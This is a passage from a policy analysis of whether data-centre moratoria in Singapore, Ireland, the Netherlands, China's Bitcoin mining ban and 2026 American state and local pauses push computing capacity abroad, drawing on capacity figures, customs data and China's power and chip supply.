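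The pause can explain only part of Johor's growth. If Singapore's data centre capacity had instead grown by 15% a year for three years from 1 GW, it would have added about 520 MW, or 29% of Johor's 1,800 MW. At 30% a year, it would have added about 1,200 MW, or two thirds. Both shares are upper limits, because some projects in Singapore went ahead and some of the blocked ones must have moved to Batam or been abandoned. For the pause to explain all of Johor's capacity, Singapore would have had to nearly triple its own. Data centres would then have used around a sixth of Singapore's electricity, and the government had imposed the pause because it did not have that much power to spare.

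The timing also suggests that new demand contributed to Johor's growth. Estimates of Johor's capacity more than doubled in the year after May 2023, although the firms making them count capacity differently. By May 2023, Singapore was already accepting projects again, and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An executive of Princeton Digital Group, which operates data centres in six countries, told The Edge Singapore that both the moratorium and the surge in AI had driven the company's rapid construction in Johor.

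Chinese companies had a reason to build in Malaysia whatever Singapore did. Until the American rule of November 2026, they could rent AI chips there that export controls kept them from buying. GDS, for example, built in Johor and also won capacity in Singapore. The Chinese share of Johor's total capacity is hard to establish because operators often do not name their tenants.

Malaysia also had cheaper electricity and labour than Singapore, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) cites regional economic cooperation as another attraction. The South China Morning Post reported that Malaysia approved about $26.6 billion of data-centre investment between 2021 and 2023, with at least a quarter going to Johor. Much of the rest probably went to sites much farther from the border, where overflow from Singapore is a less likely explanation.

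Singapore's pause certainly displaced some demand. When Singapore offered another 200 MW in 2026, companies bid for far more than that, and Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor. This is the closest thing to direct evidence of relocation in this case, though Fitch's statement is a forecast. Together, the figures suggest that the pause sent several hundred megawatts to Johor, but that new demand accounts for more of Johor's growth than the pause does.

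### Ireland's limit on grid connections

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if that was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU insisted that this was not a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry considers that it worked as one in practice (*CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*). Pressure on the system was greatest around Dublin. Data centres use roughly half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighbouring Meath, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*.

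Data centres nevertheless kept using more power. Their share of Irish electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to about 14% in 2021, when the limit began. It reached 22% in 2024, according to CRU figures cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. The limit applied to new connection offers, so companies that already had contracts could still build and expand. The CRU projects that existing contracts alone could bring the share to 31% by 2034, a rise of nine percentage points in ten years, compared with eight points in the previous three. This kind of restriction takes effect slowly, as companies use up their old contracts.

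On 12 December 2025 the CRU replaced the limit with conditions for all new applications. Under the main one, as summarised in the Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025), a new data centre can connect only if it also generates power for homes and businesses. For data centres above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW), DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists three criteria: new generation that can run on demand, on or near the site; new renewable power equal to at least 80% of the data centre's annual use; and a suitable location on the grid. Marciniak adds that storage can count as well as generation, and that its capacity must match the maximum power the data centre requests.

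A 100 MW data centre running at full power all year would use 876,000 MWh, so its owner would need about 701,000 MWh a year from new renewables. If Irish wind farms produce 30% of their nameplate capacity on average, that takes 267 MW of wind turbines. Adding 100 MW of generation or storage brings the total to almost 370 MW of new plant. An AI company could afford this. The bigger problem is the time it takes to get planning permission for wind farms and to have gas turbines delivered.

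There is much better evidence that projects waited than that they moved. Companies without a contract had no clear route to a connection for four years, and those with contracts kept building. Relocation would be hard to detect, because a large cloud company has sites in several European countries and can put its next servers in Frankfurt or Madrid without announcing that it would have preferred Dublin.

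Grid capacity was also limited in the obvious alternatives to Dublin. Marciniak cites a London Assembly report on three West London boroughs where data centres had taken up much of the grid capacity. In 2022, some housing developers there heard that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and other new demand also contributed to the shortage. Still, a company that could not connect in Dublin might have faced another long queue in London. The siting forecast by Chen, Zhou and colleagues also suggests that companies had not given up on Ireland.

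### The Dutch pauses

Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019 because of pressure on land and the grid. They resumed approvals a year later, with designated areas and limits on power. In February 2022 the national government imposed a nine-month halt on approvals for sites covering more than 10 hectares with a connection of 70 MW or more, and it later made the restriction permanent. The government exempted two areas in the north where Google and Microsoft already had large data centres.

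These rules left developers plenty of ways to keep building in the Netherlands. During the Amsterdam pause, a developer could go to another Dutch municipality. Under the national rule, it could build in an exempt area or keep a site just below the size limit. The size limit would be more of an obstacle for a company training frontier models than for a cloud company.

The best-known Dutch project to fail was Meta's planned data centre at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam. The town council approved it in December 2021, but national politicians turned against it, and Meta withdrew in July 2022. Meta was building in several countries at the time and could have put the servers in any of them. As with the cancelled project in Oldham County, Kentucky, the withdrawal could have led to relocation or a net slowdown. The Dutch case shows that a government can stop a particular large site, but not how much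 computing left the country as a result.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners compete to guess the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new bitcoins and transaction fees. Hashrate, the number of guesses all the machines make per second, measures the industry's size. One exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses per second. Mining pools are groups of miners who combine their machines and share the winnings. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance used the records of four pools to estimate where the machines were. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that these pools had about 37% of the world's hashrate.

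China's share of Bitcoin mining was falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that Inner Mongolia banned mining in March 2021, that Sichuan, Yunnan and other provinces followed in May and June, and that the national government had halted it everywhere in China by the end of June. Some companies had only seven days to shut down, according to Eco-Business' *‘Great mining migration’*.

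The world's hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, which was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, as Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, points out. The lowest daily reading was 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, although daily readings are noisy. By 21 December the total was back to 193.64 EH/s, almost the level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record of 248.11 EH/s. These later figures come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The recovery therefore took about six months. Cambridge's estimates of the leading countries' shares were as follows:

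| | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

Up to August this looks like a mass move abroad, but mining in China then grew, even though it was now illegal. Cambridge's figures imply that the world total rose by about 67 EH/s between August and January. China added 40 EH/s and the United States added 28.

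China's recorded hashrate rose from zero in August to 30 EH/s in September. The Cambridge researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month. They thought many had more likely kept mining in secret, using virtual private networks (VPNs) to appear to be in other countries. Germany and Ireland each had more than 4% of the world's hashrate in the August data, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either. The August figures therefore exaggerate how much mining had moved abroad.

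If the world total before the ban was about 194 EH/s and China had 38 to 46% of it, Chinese miners had 74 to 89 EH/s. About 40 EH/s was still running in China in January 2022, so China had lost only about half of the roughly 80 EH/s that the government banned. Because the world total had recovered, other countries must have gained about as much as China lost. This gives a rough leakage rate of around 100% for the capacity that China lost.

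Even 100% is probably too high, because some of the foreign growth would have happened without the ban. American hashrate rose from 15.7 EH/s in January 2021 to 26.2 in June, before most Chinese machines could have arrived. If it had kept growing by the same amount each month, it would have reached 41 EH/s by January 2022, or 53 if it had kept growing at the same percentage rate. It actually reached 71. By this estimate, the ban accounts for 18 to 30 EH/s of American hashrate, or 40% to 67% of the growth after June.

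Kazakhstan gained mining capacity quickly, then lost much of it for lack of electricity. Its hashrate peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Power cuts followed, and the government raised taxes on miners and cracked down on unregistered ones. By mid-2026 it had about 15 EH/s and was no longer among the ten largest mining countries, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

Covert mining persisted in China after the ban. Philpot puts the country's hashrate at about 115 EH/s in mid-2026, 12% of the world total. That is more computing than Chinese miners did before the ban, although newer machines need far less power for each guess. The estimate is less certain than Cambridge's data, whose map ends in January 2022. It comes from a company that sells services to miners, and it combines pool records with data on machine sales and software use (Hashrate Index, *Top 10 Bitcoin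 Mining Countries of 2026*, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2025) attributes the comeback partly to cheap electricity in energy-rich provinces that have built many data centres.

### Why mining is close to an upper bound

Mining machines are unusually easy to move. In 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% at the start of the rainy season to 61% at its peak, when hydropower was cheap, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. Miners were already moving equipment across the country every year before the ban. The sites they need also cost much less than AI data centers. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) puts the cost of a mining site at up to $1.2 million per megawatt. For AI, it cites estimates of $9 million per megawatt for a site that houses other companies' computers and $40 million per megawatt for one that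 sells computing power.

Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs, which exclude the machines. At the median price of $45 per MWh, a megawatt of mining uses $394,000 of electricity a year, and spreading $1.2 million of equipment over four years adds $300,000. Electricity is then 57% of the total, compared with about 7% for the AI data centre in Epoch AI's model. Unlike AI companies, miners therefore have to locate where power is cheap.

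Researchers can describe a miner's choice of location with very few variables. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) discusses a model by Sang and colleagues in which miners leaving China weigh only the price of industrial electricity and the time and cost of shipping. In that model, the ban raises the industry's global emissions by 4.4%. If miners instead spread out in proportion to where mining already takes place, emissions fall by 0.2%. Even in this simple industry, the forecast depends on where miners are assumed to go. A similar model for AI would need many more variables, including export licences.

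Security matters little to cryptocurrency miners because their machines hold nothing as valuable as an unreleased AI model. The machines exchange only short messages with a mining pool, so they don't need a good internet connection. If the power is cheap enough, miners can also put up with an unreliable host government, and they can leave if things go wrong.

The way Bitcoin pays miners also speeds up recovery. The network issues new coins at a fixed pace, however many machines are running. When Chinese miners switched off, the remaining miners divided almost the same rewards among fewer machines. Each machine earned more, so anyone with spare power had a reason to add another. A shortage of AI computing also attracts suppliers by raising prices, but new suppliers need chips that few companies can make.

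AI companies have a stronger motive than miners to find power somewhere. The Cambridge report estimates that selling AI computing brings in $1,600 to $4,000 per MWh, compared with $80 to $151 for mining. A megawatt that stands idle for a year costs an AI company at least $14 million in lost sales and a miner at most $1.3 million. Over several years, that difference could bring AI's relocation rate closer to mining's than the physical obstacles suggest. It also gives AI companies more reason to try every option at home first.

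### Distance, warning time and hardware

Much of Johor is within 50 km of Singapore. Under Qu and colleagues' assumptions about fibre-optic cables, that distance adds 0.6 ms to the response time, which no customer would notice. For most purposes Johor is an extension of the Singapore market, and moving there is like moving to the next county in the United States, except that it means crossing a national border. Canada is the closest American equivalent to Johor, but it could take only part of what a national halt would block.

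How quickly capacity fell at home depended on how much warning companies got. Singapore and Ireland let companies finish projects that already had approvals or contracts, so capacity kept growing for years and firms had time to look for other sites. China gave its miners weeks or days, and more than a third of the world's hashrate disappeared in a month. Miners had portable machines and searched worldwide for new sites, but global hashrate still took half a year to recover.

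The Sanders bill would take effect as suddenly as the Chinese ban but would spare existing data centres, so American companies would only have to find somewhere else for the chips they had on order. If they couldn't find vacant buildings with power abroad, they would have to build new sites, and the largest can take up to two years. AI computing is growing so fast that a delay that long would matter far more than six months did to Bitcoin.

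These cases also differ from American AI in scale. The whole Bitcoin network drew about 15 GW in mid-2024, judging by the Cambridge survey, whose respondents used 7.3 GW to produce 48% of the hashrate. A country with China's former share of a network that size would have 6 or 7 GW to relocate. American AI had about 15 GW at the end of 2025, with tens of gigawatts more planned by 2030. Singapore's and Ireland's blocked projects were smaller still, and most of their data centres ran ordinary cloud services, so we can learn little from them about where a company could put a 5 GW training site.

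None of the four governments that imposed these restrictions also tried to stop the hardware from leaving. China could have done so, since three manufacturers, all founded in China, make more than 99% of the world's mining machines, but miners were able to ship their equipment to Texas and Kazakhstan. The United States already controls exports of advanced AI chips, and Section 4 of the Sanders bill would go much further.

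## What American restrictions have done so far

By December 2026 Congress had passed no limit on data-centre construction, but New York and Texas had stopped issuing some of the approvals that developers need, and dozens of towns and counties had paused applications. A company that one of these governments turns away can still build elsewhere in the United States, so the American record so far is mostly evidence about whether other parts of the country take the projects, and much less about what companies would do under a national halt.

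### Maine, New York and Oregon

Maine almost became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers. Its legislature passed a bill, L.D. 307, that would have halted new projects of 20 MW or more until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. She considered a pause "appropriate" and objected only that the bill did not exempt a project already under way in the town of Jay, according to *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026).

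New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order covering those that use 50 MW or more. For up to a year, the state's environmental department will not issue them discretionary permits unless it had already accepted the application as complete. The pause ends sooner if the state finishes writing its new environmental standards, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

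The state legislature wanted a stricter rule, and on 4 June it passed a bill that would put a one-year halt on permits for data centres above 20 MW, set efficiency goals and make utilities treat large data centres as a separate class of customer (Mondaq, *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*). The bill was still on its way to Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

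New York has few large data centres to begin with. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives these figures from Cleanview, which counts large sites with a known power capacity:

| State | Operating, July 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17.4 GW | 36.4 GW |
| Texas | 7.0 GW | 98.6 GW |
| New York | 0.2 GW | 9.8 GW |

Planned data-centre capacity in New York is 48 times what operates there now, and developers would probably have abandoned much of it even without the pause. Digital Realty, a data-centre operator, told Reuters that the pause would probably push investment out of the state. It did not say whether the investment would go to another state or to another country, and only a move to another country would count as relocation here.

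Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, has asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. The trade publication DCD calls this a de facto moratorium in *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. DCD also reports that a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium in October. If adopted, it would have a far greater effect than New York's, because Virginia has more operating capacity than the other two states in the table combined.

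### The freeze in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported data centres a few months earlier, stopped new ones from connecting to the Texas grid and ordered an audit of their power demand, environmental impact and tax breaks. ERCOT, the grid operator, said at the time that it was handling requests to connect data centres totalling more than 400 GW, according to La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026). That is over four times the grid's record demand. Cleanview's figure of 98.6 GW is a better guide to what the pause affects, though developers will not build all of that either.

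The August order covered new connections, so data centres already on the grid could keep running. It also seems to have exempted smaller sites. An opinion column on the political commentary website Freedom Bunker (2026) puts the threshold at 75 MW, but it argues against moratoria and gives no source for the figure. If the figure is right, companies could still connect sites large enough for inference but too small for the biggest training runs, which already drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025.

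A data centre with its own power plant did not need a grid connection, but Abbott made this option harder too on 21 September, when he told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres until the audit was finished. The agency kept issuing some, according to a public-radio report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says ‘Communities’ Should Decide* (2026).

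Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott on 3 November, wants to go further by blocking all data-centre approvals until the legislature passes rules on electricity, water, tax incentives and residents' say in where they are built, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) reports that she repeated this demand after the election. But she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

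The freeze could therefore last a few months or more than a year. The audit and the halt on air permits were due to expire at the end of 2026, and Hinojosa does not take office until 19 January, so developers may get a few weeks to apply under the old rules. The legislature then sits for 140 days. Most state senators have signed SB 338, a bill that would set rules on cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from 1 September 2027. If Hinojosa kept approvals frozen until that date, the delay for a project that applied in August 2026 would total almost 13 months.

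The fall in share prices after the election is weak evidence of how much construction the freeze will prevent. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq share index was down more than 5% by midday, and a Morgan Stanley index of companies that rent out AI computing had fallen 12%, Freedom Bunker reports. Investors would have had less reason to sell if they expected blocked projects to move cheaply to other states. But the Democrats had also just won Congress, which could affect taxes and regulation in ways unrelated to Texas, and a shortage of new sites should help companies whose data centres are already running.

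Whether other states could take over Texas's projects depends on how many of them also restrict data centres. Goldman Sachs estimated that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned American capacity, and Texas alone about 25%. Virginia's planned 36.4 GW would by itself supply the 35 GW that American AI needs by 2030 under the lower of the two demand forecasts, but Virginia is short of power as well. Getlen cites a state review commission that thought it would be very difficult to build enough infrastructure for even half of the expected demand. With Texas closed, companies would have to compete harder for the sites elsewhere that already have electricity.

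### Local moratoria

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban on new data centres, one of the first by an American city. By March 2026 four counties in Indiana and one in Georgia had also suspended projects, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). By early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). More than 30 have done so in North Carolina alone, all since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*.

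State legislatures have been slower than municipalities to restrict new data centres. Bills to do so had appeared in 14 legislatures by July, but Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that most of the restrictions in force were municipal.

The number of local moratoria is a poor measure of how much capacity they block. Many local governments now adopt one before any developer has proposed a project, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Moratoria in North Carolina last between several months and a year, and a developer can sometimes spend that time on engineering or waiting for a grid connection. Mondaq reports that several jurisdictions have rescinded or replaced their moratoria after developers sued, and Hood County in Texas rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action.

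Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, have argued against these local pauses, writing that data centres the state refuses will go somewhere else: "Maybe Virginia. Maybe overseas." North Carolina would lose the same tax revenue either way, but a project that went to Virginia would leave the country's total compute unchanged.

### What the $198 billion counts

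Opponents of moratoria often claim that local opposition blocked or delayed $198 billion of American data-centre projects in the first half of 2026. The figure is the sum of two quarterly counts by Data Center Watch, a research group that sells reports on opposition to data centres. The group's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports the group's count for April to June, which was 45 projects worth $68 billion.

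Despite that headline, the second count also includes delayed projects. Data Center Watch's first study, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers the two years to March 2025. Of that total, $18 billion was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. If the split were the same in 2026, about $56 billion of the $198 billion would be blocked.

For that study, researchers searched local news, government filings, petitions and social media in 28 states. They classed a project as blocked if the authorities refused it or the developer withdrew it in response to opposition, and as delayed if it was behind schedule and the developer was still seeking approval. If a developer revives a blocked project, it counts as delayed and stays in the total. If a developer withdraws a project and proposes something similar nearby, the new proposal counts separately and the old one remains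 blocked. The total therefore measures how much investment ran into opposition, and was not meant to measure how much capacity the country lost.

Adding two quarters together may also count the same dispute twice, because a long one can cause delays in both. The totals also depend on a few very large projects. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* lists only 20 disrupted projects for that quarter, but they were worth $98 billion, well over half of the $156 billion that its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives for the whole year.

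Data Center Watch acknowledges that opposition is also rarely the only cause of a delay. Denning (2026) writes in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* that perhaps half of the projects due to open in 2026 will be late, and that trouble getting electricity is a big reason. A project that faces angry neighbours while it waits four years for a substation can appear in the count even if their opposition didn't delay it.

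Converting the $198 billion into power requires a guess about what the developers' figures include. If they include chips and servers, the disrupted projects would total 4.5 GW at Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt. But two projects in the first study have both a price and a capacity: 300 MW for $3 billion and 50 MW for $500 million. Both work out to $10 billion per gigawatt, which appears to cover the buildings without the computers. At that rate, the disrupted projects would total almost 20 GW, which is more than all the AI capacity the United States had at the end of 2025 but only about a seventh of what developers plan in Virginia, Texas and New York together.

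The Freedom Bunker column compares the $198 billion with AI companies' capital spending of $690 billion to $725 billion for 2026, but the two figures aren't comparable. The capital spending covers one year, much of it goes on chips, and some of it is in other countries, whereas a disrupted project might have taken several years to build. The comparison therefore doesn't show that opposition disrupted more than a quarter of the year's investment.

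### Where the blocked projects went

The first study names six blocked projects and tracks what their developers did next. The largest by far was a $14 billion plan in Arizona, which the developer Tract dropped in May 2024 when residents objected to the buildings' height, the noise and the strain on local resources. Three months later Tract announced a similar project nearby, this time with the support of Buckeye's mayor. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million data centre near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and returned to the same site in February with a building a third of the size. The project might have counted as delayed under the group's own rule because it was revived, but the study lists it as blocked.

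The other four, in Missouri, Indiana, Virginia and Oregon, have no known replacement. Together they were worth $3.3 billion, or 19% of the blocked total. Their developers may have built elsewhere without announcing it, and Tract may never build in Buckeye, so 19% is a rough estimate of the share the country lost.

Delayed projects have also had mixed results. Three of them, worth $3.9 billion, had won county or city approval by the end of 2024, although they still needed site plans or power lines. In Fort Worth, Texas, the city council approved zoning for a $750 million campus two months after its zoning commission voted against it. The three largest delayed projects, all in Virginia, were unresolved in March 2025. One of them, a $12 billion plan in Culpeper County, was inactive.

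In August 2025, Tucson's city council refused to annex the site of a large data-centre campus called Project Blue. The developer continued the project on county land. The refusal changed which government had authority over the project, but the computing capacity stayed in Arizona.

The AI Now Institute's example of a project that left Memphis is less clear. The institute cites a January 2026 news story about xAI's plan for a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi, but xAI did not leave Memphis. Its Colossus 2 site in Tennessee is now the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Mississippi site may be an expansion that would have happened anyway, placed across the state line partly to avoid opposition.

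| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Revived on the same site | DC Blox near Richmond; Project Blue near Tucson |
| Moved nearby | Tract in Arizona |
| Moved to another state | xAI in Mississippi, if it counts as a move |
| Moved abroad | No documented case among these |
| Delayed, then approved | Province Group and Plaza 500 in Virginia; Rock Creek in Fort Worth |
| Delayed, unresolved in March 2025 | Digital Gateway, Culpeper and Amazon's King George site, all in Virginia |
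| Dropped, with no known successor | Peculiar, Missouri; Chesterton, Indiana; Catlett Station, Virginia; Cascade Locks, Oregon; Oldham County, Kentucky |

The empty row for moves abroad is weak evidence that no projects moved, because Data Center Watch tracks local disputes. If a company lost a site in Indiana and put the same servers in Norway, Data Center Watch would record only that the developer withdrew.

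These cases show that local refusals are easy to get around. Tract, for example, had a similar project planned in the same area within about three months. But a developer refused under a statewide freeze has to start again in another state, with a new utility and a new place in the queue for power. No project blocked in Texas or New York in the summer of 2026 has had time to do that.

### Where the chips went

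Chip shipments can reveal relocation that companies never announce. A data centre needs chips whether it is in Norway or Indiana, and most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so nearly all of them cross a border to reach their buyers. Customs officers record each shipment's type of goods, value and origin.

Epoch AI estimates how much compute has ended up in each country by combining such records from around the world with data on domestic production. In outline, such a calculation takes the value of a country's imports of chips and servers, subtracts its re-exports, and converts the rest into computing capacity. For example, if a country imports $60 billion of AI servers and re-exports $10 billion, the remaining $50 billion buys 2 million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each. The calculation must also add chips that never cross a border, such as those Chinese companies make for use at home.

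Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute installed or delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined. Most of that 18% presumably went to companies that wanted to serve local customers, use local subsidies or meet local data rules, so the share displaced by American restrictions must be well below 18%.

The American share may also be rising. The Freedom Bunker column reports that it reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026. The column gives this figure next to Epoch's 72%, so it probably comes from the same database, but I couldn't confirm it because Epoch's summary includes only the cumulative share.

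If both figures are right, the increase is larger than it looks, because the 72% already includes the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent six months account for about 37% of everything sold so far:

1 − 2.5^(−0.5) ≈ 0.37

The American share before 2026, *s*, then follows from the average:

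0.37 × 78% + 0.63 × *s* = 72%, so *s* ≈ 68%

The share would have risen by about ten percentage points.

Large-scale relocation would have lowered the American share of new compute. Suppose the world adds 100 units of compute in six months, and the United States would receive 78 of them without any restriction. If a restriction blocks 20 of the American units and nobody builds them elsewhere, the American share falls from 78% to 72.5% (58 out of 80). If companies build all 20 abroad, it falls to 58%. Long waits for power in Virginia and two years of growing local opposition have produced no such fall.

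Some projects may have moved abroad even though the American share rose, since without the delays it might have reached 80% or more. Other policies also affect the share, especially export controls, which raise it by limiting how many chips Chinese companies can buy, even if construction in the United States stays the same. If China received large numbers of H200 chips after all, the American share would fall even if no American project had gone abroad.

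Customs records are also inaccurate because of mistakes and deliberate evasion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. An estimate based on Malaysia's records alone would count those chips as still in Malaysia. Errors of this size could badly distort the figures for a small country, but they are too small to account for the American lead.

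### When the effect of the 2026 rules could appear

Even accurate customs data for the first half of 2026 could not show the effect of the statewide restrictions, because the period ended two weeks before New York's order and five weeks before Texas's. The restrictions also did not apply to existing data centres, which continued to install new chips.

The effect will be slow to appear because governments mostly refuse permits and grid connections long before the chips would arrive. Servers lose value quickly, so companies avoid buying them until the building is nearly ready, and the largest AI sites take up to two years to build. If Texas refused a connection in August 2026 to a project that had not yet broken ground, the site would otherwise have opened in the first half of 2028, and most of its chips would have entered the country shortly before then. Refusing a connection to a half-built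 project would show up sooner, perhaps in the figures for 2027.

A replacement site abroad would need chips on a similar schedule, or later if the company started looking for land only after the refusal. Companies that rented space in finished buildings abroad could move faster. Leases, land purchases and power contracts would show such plans a year or more before the customs data, especially if the companies signing them had applications frozen in Texas or New York.

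## Measurements of China's power and chip supply

People who warn that a halt would hand China the lead assume that China could build what the United States did not. It would need electricity, finished buildings and AI chips. China has abundant electricity, and its companies seem to build data centres about as fast as American companies do, but they can get only a small fraction of the chips.

### Electricity

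The figure of 400 GW of new Chinese capacity that Anthropic cited in 2025 is out of date. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) reports official data showing 3,890 GW at the end of 2025, 16.1% more than a year earlier, which implies that China added about 540 GW. PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* gives the official additions of solar and wind. By the end of October 2026 the total had reached 4,160 GW, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), and the growth rates in that report give the additions for the latest twelve months:

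| Source | Added in 2025 | Added in the year to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 GW | 186 GW |
| Wind | 119 GW | 118 GW |
| Coal, gas, hydro and nuclear | about 105 GW | about 105 GW |
| Total | about 540 GW | about 410 GW |

Solar accounts for all of the decline. pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026) reports 123.69 GW of new solar in the first ten months of 2026, about half of the 252.87 GW the magazine reported for the same months of 2025. Most of the last group is coal. Thermal capacity, which is mainly coal, reached 1,510 GW in October 2025, up 6% from a year earlier, according to Mysteel. That is an increase of about 85 GW.

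American developers added 53 GW in 2025, about a tenth as much. That total includes 15 GW of batteries, which the Chinese figures leave out, but excludes rooftop solar, which they include. *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025*, from the American solar industry's trade association, SEIA, includes rooftops and puts new solar at 43 GW instead of 27 GW, so the two differences roughly cancel out.

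Nameplate capacity overstates how much power China gained. Solar and wind made up 47.3% of its capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22% of its electricity that year, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). At the percentages PJM uses to count capacity toward peak demand, the solar and wind added in 2025 count as about 81 GW, and the 85 GW of coal counts as 71 GW. Those percentages may not suit China, but the total of about 150 GW in one year is nearly twice the 82 GW that RAND expects the United States to gain by 2030.

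Other Chinese users want this power too. China's electricity use grew by 5% in 2025 and passed 10 trillion kilowatt-hours, according to an industry report carried in Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. That growth would supply almost 70 data centres of 1 GW each, if each used as much electricity as Epoch AI assumes for an American site. The same report forecasts tight supply in some regions in summer.

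China does seem to have room for more data centres nationally. Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026) puts the record peak demand at 1,551 GW, on 14 July. Thermal plants alone have almost that much nameplate capacity. The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party, also quotes an energy economist who takes the fall in the average plant's running hours as a sign of spare capacity. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because solar farms run for fewer hours than coal plants, so the average falls as their share grows.

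### How fast China builds data centres

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to trace the construction of a large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running 20 months later, in June 2025. A second was running by May 2026 and a third by August. On average, a building took about two years from the start of work on its shell to nearly full operation. Epoch estimates 550 days (about 18 months) for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu.

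That is no faster than in the United States, where the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI built Colossus 1 in Memphis in 122 days, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025).

Epoch's timeline for Horinger begins with an official ceremony, so it leaves out the time Huawei spent getting permits and a grid connection. China may well be faster than the United States at this stage, since it adds about ten times as much generating capacity each year. If so, its advantage is in the steps that American restrictions lengthen.

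In November 2026 Horinger had about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute. According to Epoch AI, that is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The difference in power is smaller. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a capacity of 170 MW for Horinger's computers and about 946 MW for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore needs about 2.6 times as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of compute.

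China may have larger sites that outsiders have not identified. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because China discloses little about them.

### How many chips Huawei can make

American export controls limit China's chip supply in two ways, one of which is a set of rules on finished chips. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips and has refused licences for China by default, as the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. It was published by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade.

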